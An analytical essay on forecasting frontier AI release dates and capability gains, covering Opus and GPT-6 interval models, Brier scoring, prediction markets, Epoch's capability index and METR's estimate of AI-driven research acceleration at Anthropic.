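A forecaster can allow for elapsed time by dropping the intervals that were shorter than the current wait. On day 45, three of the four Opus intervals are left (57, 60 and 70 days), and all three ended within the next 30 days. The estimated chance of a release in that period is then (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 80%, about twice what the simple formula gives.

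The other remedy is a formula in which the daily chance changes during the wait. A common choice is the Weibull distribution, which engineers use to predict when parts will fail:

P(t) = 1 − e^(−(t/λ)^k).

The number k sets how the daily chance changes and λ sets the time scale. With k = 1, this is the simple formula again. With k above 1, the daily chance rises as the wait goes on, which suits regular releases. With k below 1, it falls, which suits bunched ones. Under any of these formulas, the chance of a release in the next s days, after t days without one, is

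(P(t + s) − P(t)) / (1 − P(t)).

A k of nearly 6 would match the spread of the four Opus intervals. But four intervals are too few to justify that much confidence in Anthropic's regularity, so the table uses k = 3. With a mean of 57.25 days, this gives λ ≈ 64.1.

| Outcome | Constant daily chance | Rising daily chance (k = 3) | Observed intervals, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Opus within 30 days of the last | 41% | 10% | 17% |
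| New Opus within 60 days of the last | 65% | 56% | 67% |
| No new Opus in 75 days | 27% | 20% | 17% |
| New Opus within 30 days after day 75 | 41% | 94% | No past cases |

The choice of forecasting method matters a great deal in the first few weeks after a release and when the next one seems overdue, but little for a deadline near the mean interval between releases.

### What a 75-day wait would mean

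If Anthropic releases no new Opus by 6 December, the wait since Opus 5.5 will have reached 75 days, longer than any interval in the table. That could be chance, since more than one wait in four would last that long if a release were equally likely every day. With k = 3 it would be one in five, and with k = 6 only about one in 25. How surprising the wait looks therefore depends on how regular one assumes Anthropic's releases are, and four intervals are too few to determine that.

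A delay is also plausible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) argued that developers need to slow down enough to get through a dangerous stretch safely, though he still opposed stopping altogether. He announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pre-training for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. In *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, Gangwar (2026) notes that the delay could grow if the company isn't satisfied with its progress on security and alignment.

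The delay to pre-training does not by itself justify adding six weeks to the forecast for Opus. A model that starts pre-training in January could not have come out by 5 January even without the delay, and the next Opus may well be an existing base model with more post-training. Other measures in the essay are more relevant. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work from teams that include reinforcement learning, which is part of post-training. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its tools for detecting misuse improved. Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei expects them to recover some of the lost time.

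A delay to the next Opus model seems more likely than the remaining explanation, that Fable has replaced the Opus line. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* called Opus Anthropic's "once-flagship" line and described its future as uncertain after the launch of Fable 5, but Anthropic then released two more Opus models. The second, Opus 5.5, does most tasks about as well as Fable 5.1 and is cheaper to run than Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). A cheaper model that performs this well still has an obvious place in Anthropic's range.

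One way to combine the three explanations is to give each a starting probability and update it based on the length of the wait. The starting probabilities below are invented. A slower pace means an average of 90 days between releases, and both pace estimates use k = 3.

| Explanation | Probability before the wait | Chance of no Opus in 75 days | Probability after the wait | Chance of an Opus in the next 30 days |
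|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual pace | 70% | 20% | 38% | 94% |
| Slower pace | 20% | 66% | 35% | 51% |
| Fable has replaced Opus | 10% | 100% | 27% | 0% |

Each number in the third column is the product of the first two, divided by the sum of those products across all rows. For the usual pace, this is (0.70 × 0.20)/0.37 ≈ 38%. Weighting the last column by these updated probabilities gives a 54% chance of a new Opus in the 30 days after 6 December, far below the 94% that the usual pace alone implies.

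The answer depends on the starting probabilities. Someone who began at 85%, 10% and 5% would end up at 68%. The time of year is a reason to go lower, since Anthropic lists no new Claude model between 24 November 2025 and 5 February 2026. A forecast of about 50% seems reasonable, which is much less confident than the regular release dates from February to September would suggest.

Anthropic's next update to its most capable public model is not overdue. That series runs from Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 to Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, with intervals of 70, 42, 12, 84 and 69 days. The mean is 55 days, almost the same as for Opus, but Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, so only 27 days will have passed by 6 December.

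### Scoring a forecast

The usual score for a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score,

Brier score = (p − o)²,

where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. A forecaster who was certain and right gets 0, one who was certain and wrong gets 1, and one who always gives 50% gets 0.25. A single score depends heavily on luck, so what counts is the average over many questions.

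The release of Opus 5.5 on 22 September allows a small test of the Opus formulas, because all four intervals behind them were complete by then. The constant-chance formula gave a 41% chance of a new Opus within 30 days, and the rising-chance formula gave 10%. None appeared, so they scored 0.17 and 0.01. They gave 65% and 56% for a new Opus within 60 days, and scored 0.42 and 0.31 because none had appeared by then either. The rising-chance formula did better on both questions, but its score on the second was worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have earned.

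When a forecast is made matters as much as how accurate it is. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a release at 20% for the first 90 days of a 100-day question, then raises it to 95% for the last ten after the developer starts hinting, and the release happens. The final forecast has an excellent squared error of 0.0025, but weighting each forecast by how long it stood gives 0.9 × 0.64 + 0.1 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.58, which is poor. The forecasting site Metaculus weights scores by time in this way.

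### The record on GPT-5

The largest of these questions, *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (H559, 2023), opened on Metaculus on 15 March 2023, the day after GPT-4 came out. About 1,200 people took part. Their last combined estimate of the announcement date was 14 August 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. A separate question, *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public?* (lbiii, 2024), drew 113 forecasters, whose last combined estimate was 12 August.

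The errors of five and seven days come from the final estimates on questions that had been open for 16 and 29 months, and errors that small are impressive only in forecasts made well in advance. By early August 2025, forecasters could draw on all the news just before the launch. The same problem affects Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce a GPT-5 AI model in 2025?* (2025), where 393 forecasters finished at 99.9%. The closing figures are evidence that the crowd could follow the news, but weak evidence of whether its forecasts could have helped someone plan six months ahead.

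### The record on GPT-6

The early estimates for GPT-6 are a better test of foresight. Two weeks after GPT-5 launched, exmateriae (2025) opened the Metaculus question *When will OpenAI release GPT-6?*, which attracted far fewer people. Metaculus displayed the question's current estimate beside the older GPT-5 questions, leaving a record of how the estimate moved.

| Date of estimate | Forecasters | Median | Range | Displayed beside the question by |
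|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | 15 | 6 May 2027 | 11 November 2026 to 29 January 2028 | H559 |
| October 2025 | 16 | 9 March 2027 | 26 September 2026 to 15 December 2027 | lbiii |
| Early November 2025 | 17 | 27 May 2027 | 27 October 2026 to 16 November 2027 | H559 |
| Late November 2025 | 18 | 19 March 2027 | 24 September 2026 to 20 October 2027 | H559 |

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. This was six to nine months earlier than the median forecasts, and earlier than every forecast range by 21 to 69 days.

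This is a bad miss, but it is weaker evidence against the crowd than it seems. By Metaculus's convention, these ranges cover the middle half of the crowd's forecast, so a quarter of outcomes should fall before the lower bound even if the crowd is perfectly calibrated. The four estimates also come from largely the same few people, so they are closer to one miss than four. The late-November crowd gave GPT-6 about a 25% chance of being released by 24 September 2026. It had been released by then, so the forecast's Brier score is (0.25 − 1)² ≈ 0.56.

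The intervals between earlier whole-numbered GPT models probably misled forecasters. GPT-4 came 34 months after GPT-3, and GPT-5 came 29 months after GPT-4, a mean of 31.5 months. Adding that mean to GPT-5's launch date gives March 2028, more than 18 months too late. GPT-6 took 13 months, less than half of either earlier interval.

The crowd expected a release before March 2028, but its medians are close to the date the simple formula gives for the same two intervals. If the monthly chance of a release is constant and the mean interval is 31.5 months, the median wait is 31.5 × ln 2 ≈ 21.8 months, which gives a date of about 1 June 2027. This suggests that the forecasters gave the old intervals a lot of weight, though they may not have used the formula.

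The simple formula did better than the crowd in one respect, because the middle half of its forecast, from May 2026 to March 2029, includes the true date. Assuming a constant chance of release described Opus poorly, since its releases came at similar intervals, but it is a sensible starting point when there are only two past cases and nobody knows whether the pace has changed.

The interval between whole-numbered GPT releases depends on both how fast OpenAI builds models and when it decides to change the number. After GPT-5, it released versions numbered from 5.1 to 5.6. GPT-5.5 had a new base model, and if OpenAI had called it GPT-6, the interval would have been 259 days instead of 392.

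It is clearer to estimate the release date and the model's name separately. Someone in March 2026 might have put the chance of a new OpenAI flagship by the end of May at 90%, and the chance that OpenAI would call it GPT-6 at 15%. Multiplying them gives 13.5%. These inputs are invented, but the result is close to the March price of 14% in Manifold's play-money market *Will OpenAI release a model referred to as "GPT-6" before June 1st, 2026?* The price was 9% in May.

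GPT-6 did not arrive before June, so those two prices have Brier scores of 0.02 and 0.008. Both scores are good, but the question was easy. The simple formula with a mean of 31.5 months gives about 8% for the period from mid-March to 1 June, which would have scored slightly better than the March price. A forecaster who ruled out a release before June would have scored a perfect 0 without knowing anything about when GPT-6 was coming.

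### Forecasts for the summer of 2026

Forecasts made a few months ahead can be more useful than closing estimates or guesses made a year in advance. On 15 May 2026, Digital Applied's *Frontier Model Q3 2026 Release Forecast* (2026) gave date ranges and probabilities for five flagship models. The table shows scores for the three forecasts whose outcomes are clear from the models' release histories.

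| Forecast | Probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 between mid-August and mid-September | 78% | Released on 3 September | 0.05 |
| Claude Opus 5 in September | 72% | Released on 24 July | 0.52 |
| Gemini 4 between mid-July and early August | 70% | Still unreleased in early September | 0.49 |

The average score is 0.35, worse than forecasting 50% every time. Three forecasts are too few to judge anyone's skill, but the Opus error is large. Opus 5 came out 32 days before the start of the range that Digital Applied had given a 90% chance of containing the release date.

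The mistake came partly from assuming that developers avoid each other's launch weeks, that OpenAI would go first, and that Anthropic would then wait two or three weeks. Instead, Opus 5 came 41 days before GPT-6, and in September Anthropic and OpenAI launched two days apart. Assumptions like these about competitors can justify moving a forecast by a week or two, but not a 90% range that excludes all of July and most of August.

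### How good forecasters are on AI questions generally

Researchers at Metaculus scored the site's forecasts on 64 yes-or-no questions about AI, with topics ranging from hardware and company funding to new laws. The simple crowd forecast had an average Brier score of 0.207. A version that gave more weight to forecasters with good records, and pushed the result further from 50%, scored 0.182.

A score of 0.207 can reflect good forecasting even though it is close to the 0.25 for always saying 50%, because some questions really are close to even. If an event has a 30% chance, a forecaster who knows that and says 30% will score 0.21 on average. The researchers also simulated a crowd whose probabilities were exactly right on these 64 questions, and it scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

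The crowd did better on 88 questions that asked for a date or a number. Their score, the continuous ranked probability score, works like an average of the Brier scores for every possible yes-or-no version of the question, such as "by March?" and "by April?". The crowd scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a forecast spread evenly over the allowed range. The weighted version was slightly worse than the simple crowd here, at 0.103, because it was too confident on some questions.

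These results support using a crowd's estimate when a large crowd exists. They are weaker evidence about release dates, because a crowd that predicts hardware or legislation well may not predict releases well. The crowd was also compared with a forecast spread evenly over many years, which is easy to beat and which nobody would use for the next Opus. For a series with several past releases, a fairer test is whether the crowd beats a forecast based on the intervals between them.

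### Names, previews, thin markets and inside knowledge

A forecaster can correctly predict a release but get the model's name wrong. Digital Applied expected a "GPT-6 mini" within four weeks of GPT-6. OpenAI released cheaper versions 19 days after Astra but named them Sol and Luna, so a forecasting question about "GPT-6 mini" would have resolved as no. Rumours can be wrong in the same way. In the spring of 2026, unconfirmed reports gave 14 April as the launch date of GPT-6, but the major new model OpenAI released nine days after that date was GPT-5.5.

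The product name in a question can also make a market's price harder to interpret. In May 2026, Manifold's *Will OpenAI release a product named ChatGPT6?* stood at 86%, with a deadline of the end of 2027. Read strictly, the rules require a product named ChatGPT6, but ChatGPT is OpenAI's app and GPT-6 is a model inside it. Some traders may have bet on the strict reading and others on the release of GPT-6, so the price may not reflect the chance of GPT-6 by the deadline.

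That market was also thin. Its 11 traders had bet 194 units of play money between them, so one person could have moved the price a long way with a small bet. The GPT-6 question on Metaculus involved no bets, but it had only 16 or 17 forecasters, and their median release date jumped from 9 March to 27 May between October and early November 2025, then returned to March within weeks. A shift like that needn't reflect any news about GPT-6. When the crowd is this small, it is better to treat its estimate as one opinion among several and consider the base rate too.

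Whether a preview counts as a release can change the correct date by months. Under the rules of the larger Manifold market, a model is released once OpenAI announces it and gives commercial access to "at least some users". GPT-6 came out on 3 September under a rule like that, because selected organisations got Astra that day, and a few days later under a rule that requires public access. For Anthropic's Mythos-class models, the gap is nine weeks, from the partners' preview to the launch of Fable 5. The answer to a question about whether the public could use Fable 5 on 30 June would have been no, because the export-control suspension kept customers out until the next day.

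Inside knowledge is a different kind of problem, because it can make a market more accurate. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes a *Wired* report that OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential information in connection with prediction markets such as Polymarket, where people bet real money. The company did not disclose which bets the employee had made.

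Other suspicious trades did concern release dates. Gizmodo reports that analysts flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts as possible insider bets, including some on the launch of GPT-5 and of Sora, OpenAI's video generator. In the 40 hours before OpenAI unveiled its web browser, people opened 13 accounts and bet $309,486 on the launch date. The pattern suggests insider trading but doesn't prove that any of these people worked at OpenAI.

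A sudden jump in a real-money market may be the best available sign that a launch is hours or days away. The jump comes too late to help someone planning months ahead, and it makes the market's record overstate how well ordinary traders forecast. A fair comparison with the base rate uses the price from a date fixed in advance, such as 60 days before the deadline, when fewer people are likely to know the launch date.

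## Estimating how much better the next model will be

A model can arrive on the forecast date and still improve very little, so a forecast also needs an estimate of the gain. The two are linked by a simple identity:

progress per year = releases per year × average gain per release.

If each release adds 7 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), two releases in a year add 14 points, the same as seven releases that add 2 points each. The year with seven releases would feel much busier, but AI would have improved by the same amount.

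The identity works only if each gain is measured from the previous best score by any developer. Adding up each developer's gains over its own last model counts the same progress several times, so five developers that each improved by 14 points would seem to have raised the record by 70. Most flagships don't set a record. Segreto counted 23 flagships between January and mid-July 2026, but Epoch AI's data show only four record scores in that time, from GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5. Together they raised the record from 155.1 to 162.5, an average of 1.9 points per record and 0.3 per flagship.

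### How fast the frontier has been rising

To find out whether progress had sped up, Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the record scores from December 2021 to December 2025. Of the 149 models in the data, only 17 set a record. Epoch AI tried 5,000 possible dates for the bend between the lines and kept the one that gave the smallest errors, 8 April 2024. The record score rose by about 8 points per year before that date and about 15 per year after it.

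Epoch AI then repeated the fit on random resamples of the data. In the middle 90% of results, the pace rose by a factor of 1.3 to 3.1, between March 2023 and August 2024. We can therefore be more confident that progress sped up than about when or by how much.

A later analysis, using data to 1 September 2026, fits separate lines to reasoning models and to other models. The best reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year since September 2024, while the best models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The lines don't have to meet, and on the day OpenAI released o1-mini the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the other. This gap may explain why the connected lines bend five months before the first reasoning model came out, since connected lines can only fit a sudden jump by steepening before it.

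The pace was faster on the reasoning line because records came more often and the gains were larger. On average, the ten record-setting models on the non-reasoning line came 80 days apart and gained 1.3 points each. The 13 on the reasoning line came 53 days apart and gained 2.2 points each. Records were 1.5 times as frequent and gains were 1.7 times as large, so the pace was about 2.5 times as fast (the fitted lines give 2.3). More frequent records account for less than half of that increase.

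Frequent releases can also distort the estimate, because a busy period supplies more data points, which pull the fitted line towards it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) corrects for this by drawing a straight line from each record to the next and taking one value for every day, so a month with four records counts no more than a month with none.

That analysis tested eight kinds of curve by fitting each to the data up to a certain date and checking its predictions for the next six months. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures of capability, with or without the correction. Those three were mostly about programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning especially well. The fourth was based on WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts at a machine-learning problem and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of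 data from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect.

### What to expect from one release

ARK Invest's median interval between OpenAI releases in early 2026 was 49 days. At 14 points a year, the expected gain over that time is

14 × 49/365 ≈ 1.9 points.

Gains in ECI points are easier to picture as changes in time horizon, a measure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a task can take a skilled person before the model's success rate falls to 50%. When the ECI launched, Epoch AI found that 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. If that still holds, a gain of 1.9 points would lengthen the time horizon by about 30%, and a gain of 14 would make it about seven times as long.

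A gain of 1.9 points is smaller than the uncertainty in many scores. The 90% range is 145.3 to 148.5 for OpenAI's o3 and 159.3 to 165.8 for Claude Fable 5. One release can therefore rarely show that the trend has changed. If the pace doubled to 28 points a year, the frontier would be only 1.9 points above its old path after 49 days. Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for the next record reaches about 5 points above the trend line, and at the doubled pace the frontier would take around 130 days to get that far ahead.

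The trend line's first forecast was close to the actual score. Using the data from 1 September, it predicted that a record-setting model released on 3 September would score 165.3, with a 90% interval of 162.0 to 170.8. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that day, and Lee gives it a score of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. This is only one forecast, and its interval was wide enough to cover about seven and a half months of progress. For a record-setting model released on 31 December 2026, the line predicts a score of 169.9, with an interval of 166.2 to 176.3.

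Astra's improvement depends on which earlier model it is compared with. It scored 4 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, released 56 days earlier, which is a pace of 26 points a year. But GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April, had scored slightly higher than Sol before Epoch AI updated the index. Compared with GPT-5.5 Pro, Astra gained about 4.3 points in 133 days, or 12 points a year. Even that pace may be too high, because the update raised Sol's score by about a point and may have raised GPT-5.5 Pro's too.

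The choice of tests matters as much. Astra only matched Sol on the Artificial Analysis index at launch, but Artificial Analysis (2026) put it 6 points ahead on a revised version six days later. Lee also found that Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the ECI but scored 164 on the software version, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

A higher score also doesn't guarantee that a model can do a job. Two months later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

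### How long a model keeps the lead

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The leading model has changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median lead has lasted about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* takes this as a sign of much fiercer competition.

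The time that a leading model keeps the top score became much shorter when rivals caught up with GPT-4, but it has not become much shorter since early 2024. Based on Epoch AI's release dates, the median lead was about 48 days both for the eight leads starting with Claude 3 Opus's and for the next eight. Fable 5 still had the top score on 1 September, 84 days after its release.

The leading company also changes less often than the leading model. In eight of the 17 changes of leading model, OpenAI overtook one of its own models. It held the lead for 668 of the 831 days (80%) between the releases of Claude 3 Opus and Fable 5. The median stretch with one company ahead lasted 78 days, which implies a weekly chance of about 6% that a rival takes over. The roughly 10% used in the launch calculation above is therefore too high for a company worried only about its rivals.

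Sometimes a new leading model is effectively tied with the previous one. For example, Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.3 points, but the 90% range for each model's score was more than 6 points wide.

### Whether faster releases show AI improving itself

In June 2026 Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, suggested that release dates might show that AI is speeding up its own development. He argued that if AI can improve itself even in a very limited way, companies with such AI should release models and products more and more often. He thought this was happening at Anthropic and OpenAI but not at other companies.

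SwiftAlerts checked the claim by plotting major releases from five developers since the start of 2023. Anthropic released six models in the latest four quarters, about three times its earlier rate, and OpenAI released five, more than twice its earlier rate. Google's rate was flat until a burst in the spring of 2026, DeepSeek's was steady, and Meta's fell to zero.

In the mechanism SwiftAlerts has in mind, a model helps engineers build its successor but doesn't change itself between versions. Engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI use their companies' coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, to write the software that trains and tests the next model. A better model makes these tools better, so the next one should arrive sooner.

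The counts are too small to establish much. Anthropic had 13 releases in 14 quarters. If they had fallen at random, the chance of six or more in the last four quarters would still be 14%. For OpenAI, which had 11 releases in total, the chance of at least five is 18%. The chance of both happening by luck is only about 2.5%, but Mollick picked out these two companies after seeing their releases.

The contrast with other developers also faded quickly. Meta's rate of zero excluded Muse Spark, which was released on 8 April and then updated three times, at gaps of 92, 27 and 28 days. These updates were only point releases, but they show that a company can speed up its releases without leading the field. Muse Spark 1.2 scored 155.2 on the ECI in August, when the record was 162.5.

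SwiftAlerts says that releases could also be getting faster because of more money, better management, or a decision to release more often. It counts more efficient use of chips and the hiring of famous researchers as support for self-improvement, but these could also explain faster releases without self-improvement. The two hires it names happened in mid-June, too late to have caused the earlier releases.

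The bigger problem is that release cadence is only one of the two factors in the identity. If AI is speeding up research, the number of points gained per year should rise. A company that splits the same 14 points into seven releases instead of two has only sped up its launches. A company could also use AI to make each model a much larger improvement over the last without releasing models more often.

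### Measurements from inside Anthropic

METR looked at progress more directly. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

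The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. A chart in 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) shows its growth rate rising from about 15 to 29 points a year around October 2025. METR estimated that the new rate was 1.9 times the old one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. According to an online profile of Epoch AI, Anthropic's version relies mostly on internal benchmarks, so its scores can't be compared directly with public ECI scores.

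Growth rates can still be compared roughly. Each public figure in the table is the gain in Epoch AI's score between two models, divided by the time between them. The later period always ends with Fable 5. The earlier one starts with Claude 3 Opus for Anthropic and o1-mini for the frontier.

| Data | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, its own models | 15 | 29 | 1.9 |
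| Public ECI, Anthropic's models, split at Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 12.9 | 22.4 | 1.7 |
| Public ECI, frontier, split at GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) | 12.8 | 18.2 | 1.4 |
| Public ECI, frontier, split at Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 13.9 | 16.9 | 1.2 |

Anthropic's public models improved much faster after September 2025, but some of that improvement was catching up to the frontier. Sonnet 4.5 was 3.1 points behind the record when it came out, and Fable 5 was 0.8 points ahead of the previous record. The frontier sped up less, and moving the split by six weeks cuts the ratio from 1.4 to 1.2. Public scores are compatible with a modest acceleration across the field since late 2025, but they don't show the doubling that METR estimated for Anthropic.

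A faster pace doesn't by itself show that AI caused it. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change, and tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers.

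Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" is progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. The company told investors in early November that it might be about to meet this threshold. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) argues that it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed an early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

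### From METR's estimate to forecasts for 2027

METR's estimate had a large effect on the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research. In August the group's forecasts had barely changed (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved them sharply earlier and gave METR's report as the biggest single reason.

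They estimate that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. If the overall pace is 1.9 times the old one, the increase is 0.9, and adding 80% of that, about 0.7, to the old pace of 1 gives 1.7. With METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall pace, the same calculation gives 1.2 to 2.6. In August, even their most aggressive forecast put the chance of reaching 1.7 by November below 4%.

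All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

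Anthropic's measurements support similar dates. The company has published a graph of how much of its research and development AI has automated, and extending that trend gives a date of late 2027 for a superhuman researcher. Extending employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028, though Lifland and colleagues warn that such reports may be too optimistic. When they instead restricted their full model to scenarios with a 1.7-fold speed-up today, its median was February 2027.

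Most of these methods rely on data from one company over about a year, so they are less independent than they look. They also assume that faster progress on well-specified tasks will carry over to the rest of research, such as choosing which questions to study. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, which supports the forecasts. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the result consistent with what Anthropic and OpenAI have been saying, but allows that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck.

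Better measurements may not settle the matter soon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), a study of public models, found that the skills most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### The models outsiders cannot use

Public scores cover released models, but companies have usually been using something better for a while. Anthropic's partners, for example, had Claude Mythos Preview nine weeks before the public got the comparable Fable 5. According to OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, so OpenAI was getting new results from it before any public ranking included it.

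The size of the gap depends on how long a company holds a model back. If internal capability rises by g points a year and each model reaches the public d years after the company first has it, then

gap = g × d.

With g = 14 and a delay of nine weeks, the gap is about 2.4 points, more than the expected gain from one release. If Anthropic's internal pace is twice as fast, the gap is nearly 5 points. These figures are rough, because nobody outside the companies knows the usual delay.

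A constant delay puts the public trend behind the internal one without changing its slope, so forecasts of the next public model can still be accurate, as with Astra. But if the delay grows, progress looks slower to the public than it is. Suppose companies held models back for one month at the start of a year and three months at the end. The public would see only ten months of internal progress in that year, or 11.7 points instead of 14. If the delay then returned to one month over the following year, the public would see 14 months of progress, or 16.3 points, and might mistake this for AI speeding up its own development.

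Safety work and government review changed these delays several times in 2026, so the public trend alone can't show whether research sped up that year. News of an acceleration is also likely to reach forecasters late. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they later raised the figure to 75%. By November, after METR had looked inside one company, Lifland and Kokotajlo's group thought AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario.

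## How frequent releases change beliefs about AI progress

Few people follow capability indexes. Most judge AI progress by the latest model they have used or read about, so the way companies divide progress into releases can change how fast that progress seems. For example, GPT-5, which OpenAI launched on 7 August 2025, led several broad rankings, yet within days of the launch prominent writers took it as a sign that AI progress had stalled.

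### What OpenAI promised

GPT-4 was so far ahead in March 2023 that competitors took about a year to catch up, and many people expected another jump of that size from GPT-5. According to DeepLearning.AI's *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, *The Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2024 that GPT-5 was delayed because the project was straining OpenAI's computing capacity. Altman offered GPT-4.5 as a stopgap in February 2025. In April he announced a further delay, and OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini instead.

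Altman's public statements raised expectations for GPT-5. On a podcast before the launch, he compared the model's development to the Manhattan Project, and Windows Central quotes him describing scientists who look at their creation and ask, "What have we done?" In the opening of the launch broadcast, transcribed in Gary Marcus's *GPT-5*, Altman likened GPT-3 to a high-school student, GPT-4o to a college student, and GPT-5 to an expert with a PhD in any subject. Goldman (2025) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its most powerful AI yet* that he also called the model a "significant step" towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

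Altman had also described a more modest plan in February, when he said that GPT-5 would combine much of OpenAI's existing technology, including o3, so that users no longer had to pick a model from a menu. The newsletter Understanding AI argues that OpenAI needed to release something called GPT-5 but had no model that could meet the expectations for that name, so it used the name for a redesign of ChatGPT.

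### What OpenAI released

GPT-5 was several models under one name. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that sends each question to one of them. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, o3 and three other models as the default in ChatGPT.

GPT-5 was a solid improvement on most tests. It scored 94.6% on a set of competition mathematics problems, where o3 had scored 88.9%, and ranked first on the Artificial Analysis index. According to Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress*, it also ranked first in every category of user votes on LMArena (now Arena), at a lower price than Anthropic's mid-range Claude Sonnet. But it scored 9.9% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where xAI's Grok 4 scored 16%.

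GPT-5's launch went badly. The router failed for part of the first day, and Altman admitted in a post that the model "seemed way dumber" as a result (quoted in Willison, 2025). Users posted examples of the model making simple mistakes in mathematics and geography (Axios, *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy*, 2025). On launch day, Marcus pointed out in *GPT-5 hot take* that at least two charts in the broadcast had bars that didn't match their numbers.

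OpenAI had also removed the older models from ChatGPT without notice. Some people had built their work around them, and others missed GPT-4o's warmer manner. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. The day after the launch, OpenAI promised to bring GPT-4o back, and Willison records that all paying users had it again by 12 August. Altman later told reporters that the company had "totally screwed up some things on the rollout" (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*).

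### The verdict that progress was slowing

Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised the AI industry's claims, called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". He accepted that it was not terrible and that OpenAI had made good progress on many fronts. But he complained that it was barely better than Grok 4, released a month earlier, whereas GPT-3 and GPT-4 had each been a radical advance. It also still broke the rules of chess and misread images. He concluded that nobody with "intellectual integrity" should still believe that pure scaling, meaning larger models trained on more data with more computing power, would lead to AGI.

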